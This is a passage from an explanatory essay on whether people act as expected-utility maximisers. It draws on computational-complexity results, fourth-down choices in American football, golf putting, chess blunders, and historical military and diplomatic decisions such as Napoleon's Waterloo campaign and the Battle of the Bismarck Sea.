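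The greedy rule doesn't always find the best combination, but Camara proves that it guarantees at least half the best expected utility for a large class of goals, including this man's. The rule violates the axiom of continuity because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. If a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP is true, no tractable rule that obeys the axioms can guarantee this man any fixed share of the best payoff, however small, as the number of decisions grows.

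So the man who brackets can obey the axioms and still do very badly at achieving his own goal. His 98 bets on the pair are what someone who cared only about average winnings would choose. An economist who tested his choices would conclude that he was a perfect maximiser, but would attribute the wrong utility function to him. The man who uses the greedy rule gets much more of what he wants, even though his choices break the axioms.

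In the experiments in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), narrow bracketing best described 68% to 78% of participants, while only 6% to 13% considered their decisions together. Camara's theorems don't fully explain this result, because they concern what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit. For any fixed set of problems, a person could in principle memorise the best answers.

One objection to this work is that people aren't Turing machines, the idealised computers in the proofs. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* that the results need only the weaker assumption that people can't quickly solve problems that seem to be hard for any computer. If someone could choose in a way that Camara calls intractable, scientists could use their choices to solve those problems.

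The other objection is that the theorems depend on worst cases. A method might find the best choice within a minute in 99% of problems and produce a worse one in the rest. Camara agrees that this could be a reasonable way to choose, but it doesn't count as rational under the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. The theorems therefore leave open whether people could come close to maximising expected utility in most of the problems they meet.

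### Can costs excuse any choice?

We can defend almost any choice if we take into account the time and effort of thinking. If a man takes the first flat he sees, we can say he finds viewings unbearable, and if he views two hundred, we can say he enjoys them. Assumptions made afterwards to fit his behaviour are no better than a utility function that gives 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else.

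Researchers can test the claim by separately measuring how much time and computation decisions take, or by predicting how people's behaviour will change when these demands or the rewards change. For example, people should usually think harder when they have more to gain. Vul and colleagues tested this prediction using 25 experiments in which people repeatedly chose between two options, one of which won more often. Many people choose each option about as often as it wins, which is what they would do if they imagined one outcome before each choice and picked the option that won in it. The more money people could gain by always choosing the better option, the more often they chose it (correlation 0.61). But the experiments also differed in other ways, and Vul and colleagues had to infer from the choices how many outcomes people imagined.

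Enke and colleagues tested the effect of higher stakes more directly. In five of their tasks, they made the rewards ten times as large for some participants, by doubling the maximum bonus and paying everyone instead of one person in five. These participants responded just as weakly as the others and were just as unsure of their decisions. Defenders of resource-rational analysis could reply that more thought wouldn't have helped. That may be true, but they would need separate evidence for it, such as a trial in which people have to spend longer on each decision.

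Bossaerts (2026) discusses another awkward finding in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*. People's effort and success both vary with how hard a problem is for a computer, but people don't seem to set aside extra effort in advance for hard problems. They may have to work on a problem to discover that it is hard.

In *Is Attention Produced Optimally*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) developed a way to test whether people understand their own limits, based on how much they value tools that make it easier to pay attention, such as a planning aid for an online course. If people correctly judge how hard it is to pay attention, the value they put on these tools should rise by a predictable amount when the rewards for paying attention go up.

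### Deciding how to decide

Deciding how long to think also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. If the flat-hunter had to work out the best way to search before she began, and before that the best way to work that out, and so on, she would never view a flat.

Hansson and Mayer (1988) describe a related paradox in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*. Suppose someone wants the best route through a maze, and counts the time spent finding a route against it. The fastest way to find a route is to examine only the steps along it. But someone who did this couldn't know that there was no shorter route, and checking the alternatives would take time, so the result would no longer be the best. Nobody can guarantee the best solution in this sense unless they already know it. Hansson and Mayer conclude that people have to act on estimates.

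One reply to the regress is that people needn't deliberate about how to decide. The woman who predicts football matches can act on the first match she imagines out of habit, and Vul and colleagues can do the calculation that shows the habit is good. But this leaves unexplained why her habits are good. If she makes the same kind of prediction every day and sees the results, she can learn by trial and error. She has much less chance to learn good habits for choosing a career.

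People can also stop the regress early, because a rough decision about how long to think is often good enough. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes computer systems that first choose how precisely to calculate, and choose more precision when more is at stake. That first choice can be rough. The flat-hunter lost only 6% of her net payoff by setting her standard at 60 or 90 instead of 80, and with 50-second questions, the football predictor did almost as well imagining five matches as three.

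A harder problem is defining "the best use of limited computation". Camara argues that maximising expected utility "subject to" a time limit has no clear meaning unless we know which method the person is using. For any single problem, the best method is to have memorised the answer. Vul and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only people who act on samples, and by averaging over many decisions. Equally careful calculations based on a different assumption about how people think could produce a different standard of what is best.

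## How well do skilled people maximise when the goal is fixed?

In sport and games, skilled people usually lose little through poor choices, but they can go on making the same mistake for decades. The rules define winning in advance, so researchers with enough data or computing power can often work out the best choice and measure directly how much players lose by choosing differently. When a game ends in either a win or a loss, players maximise expected utility by maximising their chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

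### Payoff loss in backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move their pieces around a board, and the first to remove all their pieces wins. Suppose a woman has three pieces left, 6, 5 and 3 steps from leaving the board, and she rolls a 6 and a 1. The 6 removes the furthest piece. She can use the 1 on either of the others, which leaves her needing 5 and 2 steps or 4 and 3. She will get only one more roll before her opponent finishes, so she wins only if that roll removes both pieces.

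Both choices leave seven steps to go. She removes both pieces and wins on 19 of the 36 possible rolls (52.8%) if she needs 5 and 2, but on only 17 (47.2%) if she needs 4 and 3. Choosing wrongly therefore has a payoff loss of 5.6 percentage points, whatever she rolls next. She will often win after choosing wrongly, so the result of one game is poor evidence of how well she chose.

We can score a player over a whole game by averaging her losses over all her decisions. If this is her only mistake in 20 decisions, she loses 0.28 points per decision. A player who makes ten mistakes of 0.1 points each in 20 decisions loses only 0.05 points per decision, though he finds the best move only half the time. Earlier in the game there are too many continuations to count, so backgammon programs estimate the winning chances instead.

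### Fourth down in American football

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and earns four more if it succeeds. On fourth down, a team can "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent gets the ball where the play ended. The team can instead punt, which gives the opponent the ball further from scoring, or try a field goal, which is worth three points.

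Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used records of 732 National Football League games to compare these choices. For each position on the field, he estimated by how many points a team with the ball would go on to outscore its opponent. He valued kicks by their actual results, but teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so he valued those attempts by the results of 4,733 third-down plays. He used only the first quarter of each game, when teams have little reason to protect a lead or take desperate risks.

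Suppose a team is two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain, but the team must then kick the ball to its opponent, so the three points are worth only 2.4. A touchdown is worth 6.4 after the same adjustment. A failed touchdown attempt is worth about 1.5, because the opponent starts next to its own goal line. With a 45% chance of success, trying for the touchdown is worth 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5, or about 3.7 points. Doing so instead of kicking raises the team's chance of winning by about three percentage points, yet teams kicked all nine times they were in this position.

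Across the field, going for it was better on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. Kicking was better on 1,604, and teams went for it on only 9 of those. Teams therefore made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 60% if they had always kicked.

The effect on winning was much less dramatic. The average mistaken kick reduced a team's chance of winning by less than one percentage point. Romer estimated the total loss at about 2.1 percentage points per game, or slightly more than one win every three seasons. *What was lost?* compared teams that went for it with similar teams that didn't, and found a similar loss of 0.4 wins a year.

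Romer checked whether coaches had good reasons to kick. If they could tell when their own team was likely to fail, their teams should have done unusually well when they did go for it, but the results of 1,338 attempts almost exactly matched predictions based on third-down plays. He also found no sign that a very bad play damaged a team's later performance. Aaron Schatz, who ran the website Football Outsiders, objected in Scientific American that defences would adapt if teams went for it more often. That could reduce the gains, but at the two-yard line going for it is still better if it succeeds more than 18% of the time.

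### Were the coaches mistaken?

Romer suggested a test of whether coaches kicked by mistake or because they or the fans disliked seeing the chance of winning fall. Better data and analysis would gradually correct a mistake, but wouldn't change behaviour caused by that dislike.

Their behaviour did change, but slowly. According to Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down*, teams went for it 456 times in 2004, 451 times in 2014 and 766 times in 2024. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* reported a record 837 attempts with a week of the 2025 season left. Seasons are now one game longer, but that explains little of the rise.

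*Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that coaches' tolerance of risk grew over nine seasons in every part of the field and at every level of win probability it examined, so the rise did not come only from losing teams. Attempts also succeeded more often, 57% of the time in 2024 against 46% in 2014, so coaches were partly responding to better odds. But coaches were already too cautious by Romer's calculations, which used the old odds.

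The change could mean that coaches had been mistaken, or that they had wanted to keep their jobs. The Baseline Scenario (2009), an economics blog, complained that commentators call a sound gamble on fourth down a bad decision when it fails. A coach who expected this might kick to avoid the blame, even if he knew that kicking made his team less likely to win. Once commentators had learned the figures, going for it would have put his job at less risk. Romer's test can't separate these explanations, because better analysis would change what coaches do under either one. Comparing coaches with secure jobs to coaches in danger of dismissal would be more informative.

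The best choice in football can also only be estimated. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) fits its models to 229,635 first-down plays, but these come from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one result. Estimates of winning chances are therefore less certain than they would be if each play had an independent result. This matters when two choices are close, but much less at the two-yard line, where the choices are further apart.

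### Putting for par and for birdie

In most professional golf tournaments, the player who takes the fewest strokes over 72 holes wins. Each hole has a par, which is roughly the number of strokes a professional needs. A score of one stroke under par is called a birdie, and one stroke over is called a bogey. Par doesn't affect who wins, so a putt for birdie matters as much as the same putt for par.

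*Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (Pope and Schweitzer, 2011) analysed 2.5 million putts by 421 professional golfers, using laser measurements of where each ball lay. At equal distances, golfers were about two percentage points less likely to hole a putt for birdie than one for par. The researchers also found 2,828 pairs of putts on the same hole in the same round, with starting points less than an inch apart. Golfers holed 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts in these pairs. Pope and Schweitzer think that a bogey feels like a loss, so golfers concentrate harder to avoid one.

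Part of the gap arises because a par putt is more often a golfer's second putt on the green, so he has already seen how the ball rolls. Allowing for earlier putts reduced the gap by 20% to 30%. The gap was only 0.6 to 0.8 points on holes where golfers had played their previous shot from far away and so had probably learned little from watching it land.

In *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021) studied two US Open holes that the organisers had changed from par 5 to par 4 without altering them much. According to the University of Denver, players took up to 0.19 fewer strokes on one hole and up to 0.22 fewer on the other when par was 4. This supports the idea that par itself affects how golfers play.

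Pope and Schweitzer estimate that a golfer would save about one stroke per tournament by putting as well for birdie as for par. That is less than 0.4% of his total of roughly 280. But because prizes rise steeply towards the top, the saving would have earned each of the top 20 golfers of 2007 about $640,000 more that year, an average increase of 17.6%.

One stroke may be too high an estimate. Golfers attempt about 45 birdie putts per tournament, so a gap of 0.7 percentage points would lose them only a third of a stroke. They may also be unable to concentrate fully on every putt, in which case they could improve at birdie putts only by getting worse at others.

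Some golfers may also care about par for its own sake. Tiger Woods said in 2007 that he thought making big par putts was more important than making birdie putts. The rules determine who wins the tournament, but a player may also want to avoid bogeys.

### Chess positions with known answers

Computers have solved every chess position with six or fewer pieces by working backwards from the end of the game. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these solutions to find blunders, defined as moves that turn a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. They examined 24.6 million positions from online games between amateurs and 880,000 from international tournaments.

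They measured a position's difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders. Their simple model assumes that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The best fit for *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The table shows the blunder rates this model gives.

| Legal moves that are blunders | Random player | Online amateurs | Tournament players |
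|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8% |

The two groups differ in more than skill, since many of the online games allowed each player only three minutes. But within each group, players with higher ratings also blundered less.

Difficulty mattered even more than skill. Some of the world's best players, rated 2700, blundered more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a player had blundered, using equal numbers of blunders and sound moves. It was right 75% of the time given the difficulty of the position, 55% given only the players' ratings, and 53% given only the time left. When the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, the program's accuracy using ratings alone rose to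 62%.

In the three-minute games, blunders increased sharply when a player had less than about ten seconds left. Above that, extra time made little difference. Players blundered more on the moves they spent longer on, probably because they found those moves harder.

A blunder rate measures lost payoff only roughly. Turning a win into a draw gives up half a point if both players are perfect from then on, but a human opponent may blunder in return. The blunder rate also doesn't measure how well a player chooses among moves that should all lead to a draw, though a player may do better against a human by choosing the one that is hardest to answer.

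### What skill and high stakes correct

High stakes didn't eliminate the errors in football or golf. When Romer wrote, head coaches earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth lost or left their jobs annually. He notes that a 1978 study had already found coaches too cautious. In golf, Pope and Schweitzer found no relationship between a player's world ranking and the gap between his success rates on par and birdie putts. The gap shrank from 3.8 percentage points in the first round to 2.1 in the last, when more is at stake. They suggest that by then golfers pay more attention to their rivals' scores and less to par.

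Skill may help most when mistakes are easy to notice. A chess player who blunders often sees why within a few moves, but a coach who kicks from the two-yard line and loses can't tell whether the kick was to blame. He would need to compare more than 2,000 games with the kick and as many without it to distinguish a difference of three percentage points in the chance of winning clearly from luck. The whole league faced this situation nine times in the first quarters of the three seasons Romer studied. Romer also cites studies of tennis serves and soccer penalty kicks that found no large departures from the best strategy. In both, players see at once whether a shot worked, and opponents can exploit predictable habits.

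In football, 959 of the 968 wrong choices were kicks, so the errors were far from random. Golfers' errors were also consistent, with 94% of them doing worse on birdie putts. Chess blunders look more like random slips, because they are more common when there are more bad moves available. But Anderson and colleagues found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they give, the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by throwing it away, so a hidden goal probably doesn't explain the blunders. Stronger players may share a rule of thumb that fails in those positions.

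### Where nobody can compute the best choice

These results don't give a general error rate for skilled people. Romer studied one kind of decision, and he says his evidence can't show whether teams choose badly on other plays. Researchers also tend to pick decisions where they suspect a mistake.

The chess results suggest that a good record isn't enough to predict how well an expert will handle an unfamiliar problem. The record may come mostly from easy decisions, and even the best players blunder often in dangerous positions. A general or a head of government may face a decision only once, and nobody can count the bad options beforehand.

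The small losses in football may not carry over to other decisions either. A team that kicks from the two-yard line still has a good chance of winning, and it plays again the following week. Someone who is just as overcautious when choosing a medical treatment could lose far more from a single choice.

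## Did historical leaders with steady aims act like expected-utility maximisers?

The historical evidence doesn't show that leaders with steady aims acted like expected-utility maximisers. Leaders seldom wrote down how likely they thought each outcome was, or how much they wanted it. A modeller can often find beliefs and values that make a famous decision look sensible, but without those records it is hard to tell whether the leader maximised expected utility or was merely cautious, followed a rule or guessed well.

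### Napoleon divides his army

In June 1815, Napoleon had 124,000 men against two armies preparing to invade France: Wellington's 93,000 Anglo-Dutch soldiers and Blücher's 118,000 Prussians. He planned to defeat one before the other could join it. On 16 June he beat Blücher at Ligny, but about 90,000 Prussians retreated in reasonable order. The next day he sent Marshal Grouchy after them with about 30,000 men. On 18 June, while Grouchy fought the Prussian rear guard at Wavre, other Prussian troops reached Waterloo and helped Wellington defeat Napoleon.

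The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who served with that rear guard, blamed Napoleon. He thought Napoleon had overestimated his victory at Ligny, misjudged which way the Prussians were retreating, and ordered a simple pursuit. Napoleon, dictating his account in exile, blamed Grouchy for not being at Waterloo. Napoleon had given Grouchy his first orders aloud, and no reliable record of them survives.

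*A game-theoretic analysis of the Waterloo campaign* (Mongin, 2017) models the decision as a zero-sum game between Napoleon and Blücher, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Grouchy carries out Napoleon's orders, and Wellington stays where he is. Napoleon can keep his army together, send Grouchy to block the way west to Wellington, or send him east to pursue the Prussians. Blücher can march west to join Wellington or east towards Germany. Only Blücher knows how badly Ligny weakened his army, so he can choose his direction based on its condition.

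To illustrate, Mongin gives Napoleon these values and beliefs:

- Beating Wellington is worth 1 and losing to him −1. Beating Blücher is worth ½ and losing to him −½. A Prussian retreat without a fight is worth ¼.
- There is a one-in-three chance that Blücher is badly weakened. If he is, Grouchy would certainly beat him, and if he isn't, Grouchy would certainly lose.
- Napoleon's whole army would certainly beat Wellington alone. Without Grouchy, the chance is two in three.
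- Against both allies together, the whole army has a 50% chance if Blücher is weakened and 10% if he isn't. Without Grouchy, the chances are one in three and zero.

Suppose Napoleon orders Grouchy to block Blücher, and Blücher goes west only if his army is still strong. The battle with Wellington is worth ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = ⅓ to Napoleon. The chance that Blücher is weakened and retreats adds ⅓ × ¼, and the chance that he is still strong and defeats Grouchy subtracts ⅔ × ½. The total is about 0.08. The same method gives the other payoffs.

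| Napoleon's option | Blücher always goes west | West only if weakened | West only if strong | Always east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the army together | −0.80 | 0.83 | −0.38 | 1.25 |
| Block | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Pursue | −1.17 | −0.28 | −0.72 | 0.17 |

Mongin assumes that each player chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. For Napoleon that option is blocking, which never brings him less than 0.08. Blücher's best reply is to go west only if he is strong, and neither player could then do better by changing his own plan. In a simpler version, where the French have no chance against both allies unless Blücher is weakened, Napoleon should block rather than keep his army together if the probability that Blücher is still strong is higher than the probability that Wellington would beat a French army without Grouchy. Dividing the army would then be a cautious decision,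 though historians have often called it a blunder.

Pursuit has a worse worst case than staying together, whatever the exact numbers. Mongin concludes that Clausewitz's version implies that Napoleon was irrational, although Clausewitz explained the decision as sensible, given a false belief.

### Caution or expected utility?

Mongin's argument against Clausewitz depends on the worst-case rule. The payoffs in the table are expected utilities, but Napoleon doesn't assign probabilities to Blücher's four plans, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would. Suppose Napoleon was sure that he had crippled Blücher and that he could beat Wellington without Grouchy, which is roughly what Clausewitz thought he believed. If the Prussians went east, pursuit would be worth 1.5 and either alternative 1.25. Pursuit would have the highest expected utility if he was more than about 89% sure that they were going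 east. Clausewitz's Napoleon could therefore have been maximising expected utility with badly mistaken beliefs.

The block isn't always best with Mongin's own numbers either. If Napoleon expected a weakened Blücher to go east, he should have kept his army together unless he thought there was at least a 59% chance that a strong Blücher would march west.

The surviving letters don't settle what Napoleon ordered. In one, he sent Grouchy towards Gembloux and Namur, away from the Prussians, but also told him to find out whether Blücher meant to join Wellington. Grouchy replied that evening that he would try to prevent them from joining. Mongin assumes that Napoleon was rational, infers that he ordered Grouchy to block the Prussians, and then explains the order by his rationality. Mongin admits that this is circular but thinks it acceptable if the resulting account explains enough different evidence.

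This interpretation applies the principle of charity, but it can't be charitable to both men. If Napoleon ordered Grouchy to block the Prussians, Grouchy's decision to pursue them is hard to explain. Mongin thinks it better to doubt Grouchy's judgement than Napoleon's, given their records. That may be reasonable, but it means Napoleon's reputation for good decisions is part of the evidence that this decision was good.

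### Planning for what the enemy can do

The US Army once taught its officers a similar caution. According to Haywood's *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954), American doctrine told a commander to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success, given what the enemy was capable of doing to oppose it. Haywood compared this doctrine with game theory and applied it to two decisions from the Second World War.

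In early 1943, before the Battle of the Bismarck Sea, Japan planned to ship 6,900 soldiers from Rabaul to Lae, in New Guinea. The convoy could sail north of the island of New Britain, where the forecast was for cloud and rain, or south of it, where the weather was clear. The American general George Kenney had to decide where to concentrate his search aircraft. If the decision is modelled as a game, the payoffs are the number of days on which he could expect to bomb the convoy.

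| Kenney's search | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| South | 1 day | 3 days | 1 day |

Searching the north gave the Allies the better worst case. The Japanese would face at most two days of bombing if they went north, but might face three if they went south. Both sides chose the north, and the Allies sank all eight transports and four of the eight destroyers.

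This reasoning doesn't depend on how likely the convoy was to take either route. If Kenney had thought there was only a 10% chance that it would go north, searching the south would have given him an expected 2.8 days of bombing (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3), against 2 in the north. An expected-utility maximiser who valued each day equally would then have searched the south, but a commander following the worst-case rule would still have searched the north. According to a NASA classroom exercise on the battle, each search plan has a total of four possible days of attack across the two routes, so a commander who compares totals has no reason to prefer either plan. Comparing totals is equivalent to treating the two routes as equally likely.

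Worst-case reasoning and expected-utility maximisation lead to the same choice if the commander expects a sensible opponent. The northern route was never worse for the Japanese and could be better, so Kenney had some reason to expect them to take it even if he knew nothing else.

Kenney knew more than Haywood's paper assumed. Allied codebreakers had read messages about the convoy's destination and timing, and the Royal Australian Air Force credits planners with correctly deducing its likely route. According to *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (1990), facts that emerged long after Haywood wrote bear on the core of his paper. If Kenney was 90% sure the convoy would take the northern route, he could expect two days of bombing from searching the north and only 1.2 from searching the south, so he didn't need a worst-case rule, though it would have led him to give the same order.

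After war games that predicted the loss of four transports out of ten, the Japanese planners gave the operation a 50–50 chance of success. They went ahead because the alternative was to land the troops further away and march them more than 140 miles through swamp, mountains and jungle. We can't judge from the probability alone whether that was the better gamble, because it also depends on how much they valued a full force at Lae compared with a smaller or later one.

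### Inferring utilities from alliances

In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita looked for patterns across wars and lesser conflicts between 1816 and 1974. He assumed that one dominant leader in each state decides whether to fight, and that this leader won't start a war with a negative expected utility.

He inferred the utilities from alliances. If two states have similar military commitments, they presumably want similar things, so neither has much to gain by forcing the other to change its policies. Call the similarity of their alliances *s*, on a scale from −1 to 1. The attacker's chance of winning, *p*, is its share of the two states' combined strength, adjusted for the distance its forces have to travel. For two states with no outside help, and no expected change in their alliances, the attacker's expected utility is

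*p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × (*s* − 1) = (2*p* − 1) × (1 − *s*).

If the attacker has 60% of the strength and *s* is 0.2, its score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and its target's score is −0.16. The full calculation adds the help each side could expect from other states, along with likely changes in their relations.

More than four-fifths of the states that started wars had positive scores, while most of the states they attacked had negative ones.

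But a much simpler rule could explain part of this success. In the formula, 1 − *s* is never negative, so the stronger of two isolated states never has a negative score and the weaker never has a positive one. Leaders who knew nothing about utilities and simply avoided attacking stronger states would produce the same pattern. Alliances affect whether a war is worth starting only through other states that might join in. A fair comparison would therefore measure how much better the whole theory predicts than the rule "don't attack anyone stronger".

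The theory is also hard to refute, because it allows a state with a positive score to go to war but doesn't predict that it will. The many strong states that left weak neighbours alone therefore don't count against it.

Other political scientists criticised both the theory and its measurements. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1984 that the book misapplied expected-utility theory. One difficulty is that the value of attacking depends on how the other side would respond and on what would happen without an attack. In 1999, Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter showed that Bueno de Mesquita's statistic for comparing alliances measures whether two states rank their partners in a similar order, which they may do even if their commitments are very different. Bueno de Mesquita revised his model in 1985 to allow for different attitudes to risk, but he inferred these from alliances too.

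The most serious problem with using these data to judge whether individual leaders maximise is that they contain nothing about the leaders. A ruler who inherits a set of alliances is assigned the utilities derived from them, whatever he wants. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, describe a case where this would have been badly wrong. In January 1762, Russia, Austria and France were close to defeating Frederick the Great of Prussia when the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter, idolised Frederick, and he made peace at once and ordered his armies home. Nobody could have predicted this from Russia's alliances on the day he took the throne.

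### How Bismarck reasoned

In "The Rarity of Realpolitik" (2018), the political scientist Brian Rathbun uses evidence of what leaders considered before acting, such as letters and minutes, to argue that few leaders reason as coolly as theories of international politics often suppose. His main example is Otto von Bismarck, who led Prussia through the wars that unified Germany. Rathbun's standard of rational thinking requires a leader to try to see the situation as it is, not as he would like it to be, and to deliberate about the options instead of acting on impulse or habit.

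Bismarck's dispute with his conservative mentor Leopold von Gerlach illustrates the standard. Gerlach thought Prussia should have nothing to do with the French emperor Napoleon III, whom he regarded as an illegitimate product of revolution. Bismarck also disliked revolution, but he wanted to keep France as a possible partner, if only because other states would then have to treat Prussia with more respect. In an 1860 letter, he complained that nobody can play chess if 16 of the 64 squares are out of bounds from the start.

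Bismarck argued in much the same way in 1866, after Prussia defeated Austria. King Wilhelm wanted to punish the Austrians by taking territory, but Bismarck persuaded him to accept a milder peace, since Prussia might need Austria's friendship later and a longer war could bring France in.

Rathbun presents this way of thinking as exceptional, and Gerlach's and the king's resistance to Bismarck supports that view. But it doesn't follow that the others were further from maximising expected utility. Bismarck accused Gerlach of a mistake, yet Gerlach may have cared about legitimate monarchy for its own sake. If so, he gave up a useful partner for something he valued more, and his payoff loss, judged by his own goal, could have been small.

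Deliberating doesn't make someone a maximiser either. Bismarck compared options and thought ahead, but he didn't leave probabilities and utilities that a historian could check. Keeping every option open is good advice under many theories of choice. People can also choose well without deliberating, as Friedman and Savage's billiard player does, so we can't infer how often other leaders chose badly from how rare Bismarck's habits were.

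The evidence also varies in quality. Bismarck wrote the letters to Gerlach before he knew how his policy would turn out, but he wrote his memoirs after losing office in 1890, when he had good reason to make his career look as if it had followed a plan.

### Rational states without expected utility

In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato reach almost the opposite conclusion from Rathbun, arguing that most states are rational most of the time. They call a state's policy rational if it rests on a credible theory of how international politics works and emerges from real deliberation among the decision-makers, even if the policy fails disastrously. The decisions they defend as rational include Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, both in 1941. Those they call non-rational include the American landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961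 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

They reject expected utility as the standard. They argue that leaders deciding on war or peace lack the data to calculate probabilities, so leaders don't maximise expected utility and shouldn't try to. In their view, a leader needs a theory to understand the situation at all, and expected-utility theory doesn't provide one.

A defender of expected utility could answer that Savage's version needs only the leader's own degrees of confidence, which could come from a theory of international politics. A leader could have such probabilities, but one with no settled view of whether an enemy will fight may not. People's choices in Ellsberg's problem suggest that they can lack probabilities even for the colour of a ball drawn from an urn.

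Several reviewers objected that Mearsheimer and Rosato's standard is too easy to meet. The many respectable theories of international politics can together support most policies that a government is likely to discuss seriously. The deliberation requirement is stricter, but someone has to judge whether a debate was open enough, usually from incomplete minutes and with the result already known.

Much of the disagreement with Rathbun is about definitions. He asks whether individual leaders think objectively and deliberately, and finds that few do. Mearsheimer and Rosato ask whether a government debated a policy that some credible theory supports, and find that most did. A government could pass their test even if its members had no common goal and agreed on a policy with much lower expected utility for every one of them than an alternative they had discussed.

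### The dispute over analytic narratives

Mongin's study is an analytic narrative, which combines a historical account with a formal model, usually from game theory. Robert Bates and four colleagues introduced the name in a 1998 book whose case studies ranged from politics in medieval Genoa to the international coffee trade. The social theorist Jon Elster attacked the book in 2000 for "excessive ambition".

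Mongin groups the objections under three headings: the events are too complicated or poorly documented to model, the models are technically inadequate, and rational-choice theory is too flawed to use. Bates and his colleagues replied that Elster was really objecting to rational-choice theory itself. Mongin agrees with them that we can't learn much about analytic narratives from the third objection because it is too general. But he thinks Elster was right about some of the cases, which involve too many people over too long a period.

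Elster also complained that the authors ignored uncertainty, but they answered that some of their models included it. Mongin distinguishes uncertainty about chance events from uncertainty about an opponent, and notes that the early studies modelled only the first kind.

Mongin defends military campaigns as better material because a few identifiable commanders make the main decisions, both sides usually want to win, and the participants themselves discuss whether their decisions were sensible. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Waterloo Campaign* (2009), he also proposed that authors should justify their choice of case by the questions historians have left open and the data available to answer them, and should say what a model can add to an ordinary narrative. The later version raises the "troubling" possibility that analytic narratives may work best where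 ordinary narratives already work well.

These rules would improve the choice of subject, but a modeller who knows how the story ends can still easily adjust the payoffs, as Napoleon's last attack at Waterloo shows. At about 7.30 in the evening, Napoleon sent in the Old Guard, his final reserve. Clausewitz thought Napoleon no longer knew what he was doing. Others have suggested that he knew he had lost and wanted a grand ending to his legend. A modeller can make the attack maximise expected utility by assigning a high enough utility to a glorious defeat, but the attack itself may be the only evidence for that utility.

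Focusing on famous leaders also biases the evidence. Byman and Pollack observe that notoriously aggressive or risk-tolerant rulers, such as Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, regularly went to war. They concede that this may reflect selection, because equally aggressive rulers who stayed at peace might never have become known for it. Judgements of skill have the same problem. If Elizabeth had lived a few months longer, historians might now cite Frederick as a reckless gambler, even though his decisions up to her death would have been the same.

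A single name can also stand for several people with different aims. In Haywood's other case, from Normandy in August 1944, the German commander Günther von Kluge would have preferred to withdraw, but Hitler ordered him to attack. A model with one player called "Germany" would have to assign both men's preferences to that player. In Prussia in 1866, the king wanted territory and his minister didn't. Even if each man's preferences were perfectly consistent, the resulting policies might not have been, because each man might have won some of their arguments.

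### What a fair test would record

A fair test would need a record made before anyone knew the result. It would list the options the leader seriously considered, the possible outcomes of each, and how likely and how desirable he thought each outcome was. To measure how much he wanted each outcome, researchers could ask what risk of defeat he would accept for a complete victory instead of a partial one. They would also need to note who made the final decision and who disagreed.

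Armies could collect some of this in their normal planning. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, found that nearly fifty years after Haywood's article, the US Army still had no official method for working out the payoffs in such a game. He proposed ten steps for deriving them from the analysis a staff already does when planning an operation, and used the Tannenberg campaign of 1914 as his historical example. A staff that followed such steps before a battle would leave a dated table of payoffs, which nobody could adjust afterwards to make the commander look better or worse. The staff would still have to add probabilities for the enemy's choices, because Cantwell's method, like Haywood's doctrine, is based on what the enemy can do rather than how likely it is to do it.

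Verbal descriptions of likelihood wouldn't be precise enough to tell us what probabilities a leader had in mind. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. A decision to send weapons to Yugoslavia might maximise expected utility at one end of that range and not at the other.

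Researchers should also choose the decisions in advance, for example by taking every occasion over a ten-year period when a government considered using force. This would include crises that ended quietly. They could then compare expected utility with simpler rules, such as preparing for the worst case or never attacking a stronger state. The informative decisions would be those where the rules lead to different choices, as they would have if Kenney had been nearly certain that the convoy was going south.

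## Do losses push inconsistent people towards expected utility?

Losses push inconsistent people only part of the way towards expected utility. They give people a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences and to hold accurate beliefs about anything they often bet on. They give a weaker reason to satisfy the independence axiom, and hardly any reason to be able to compare every pair of options.

### How a money pump works

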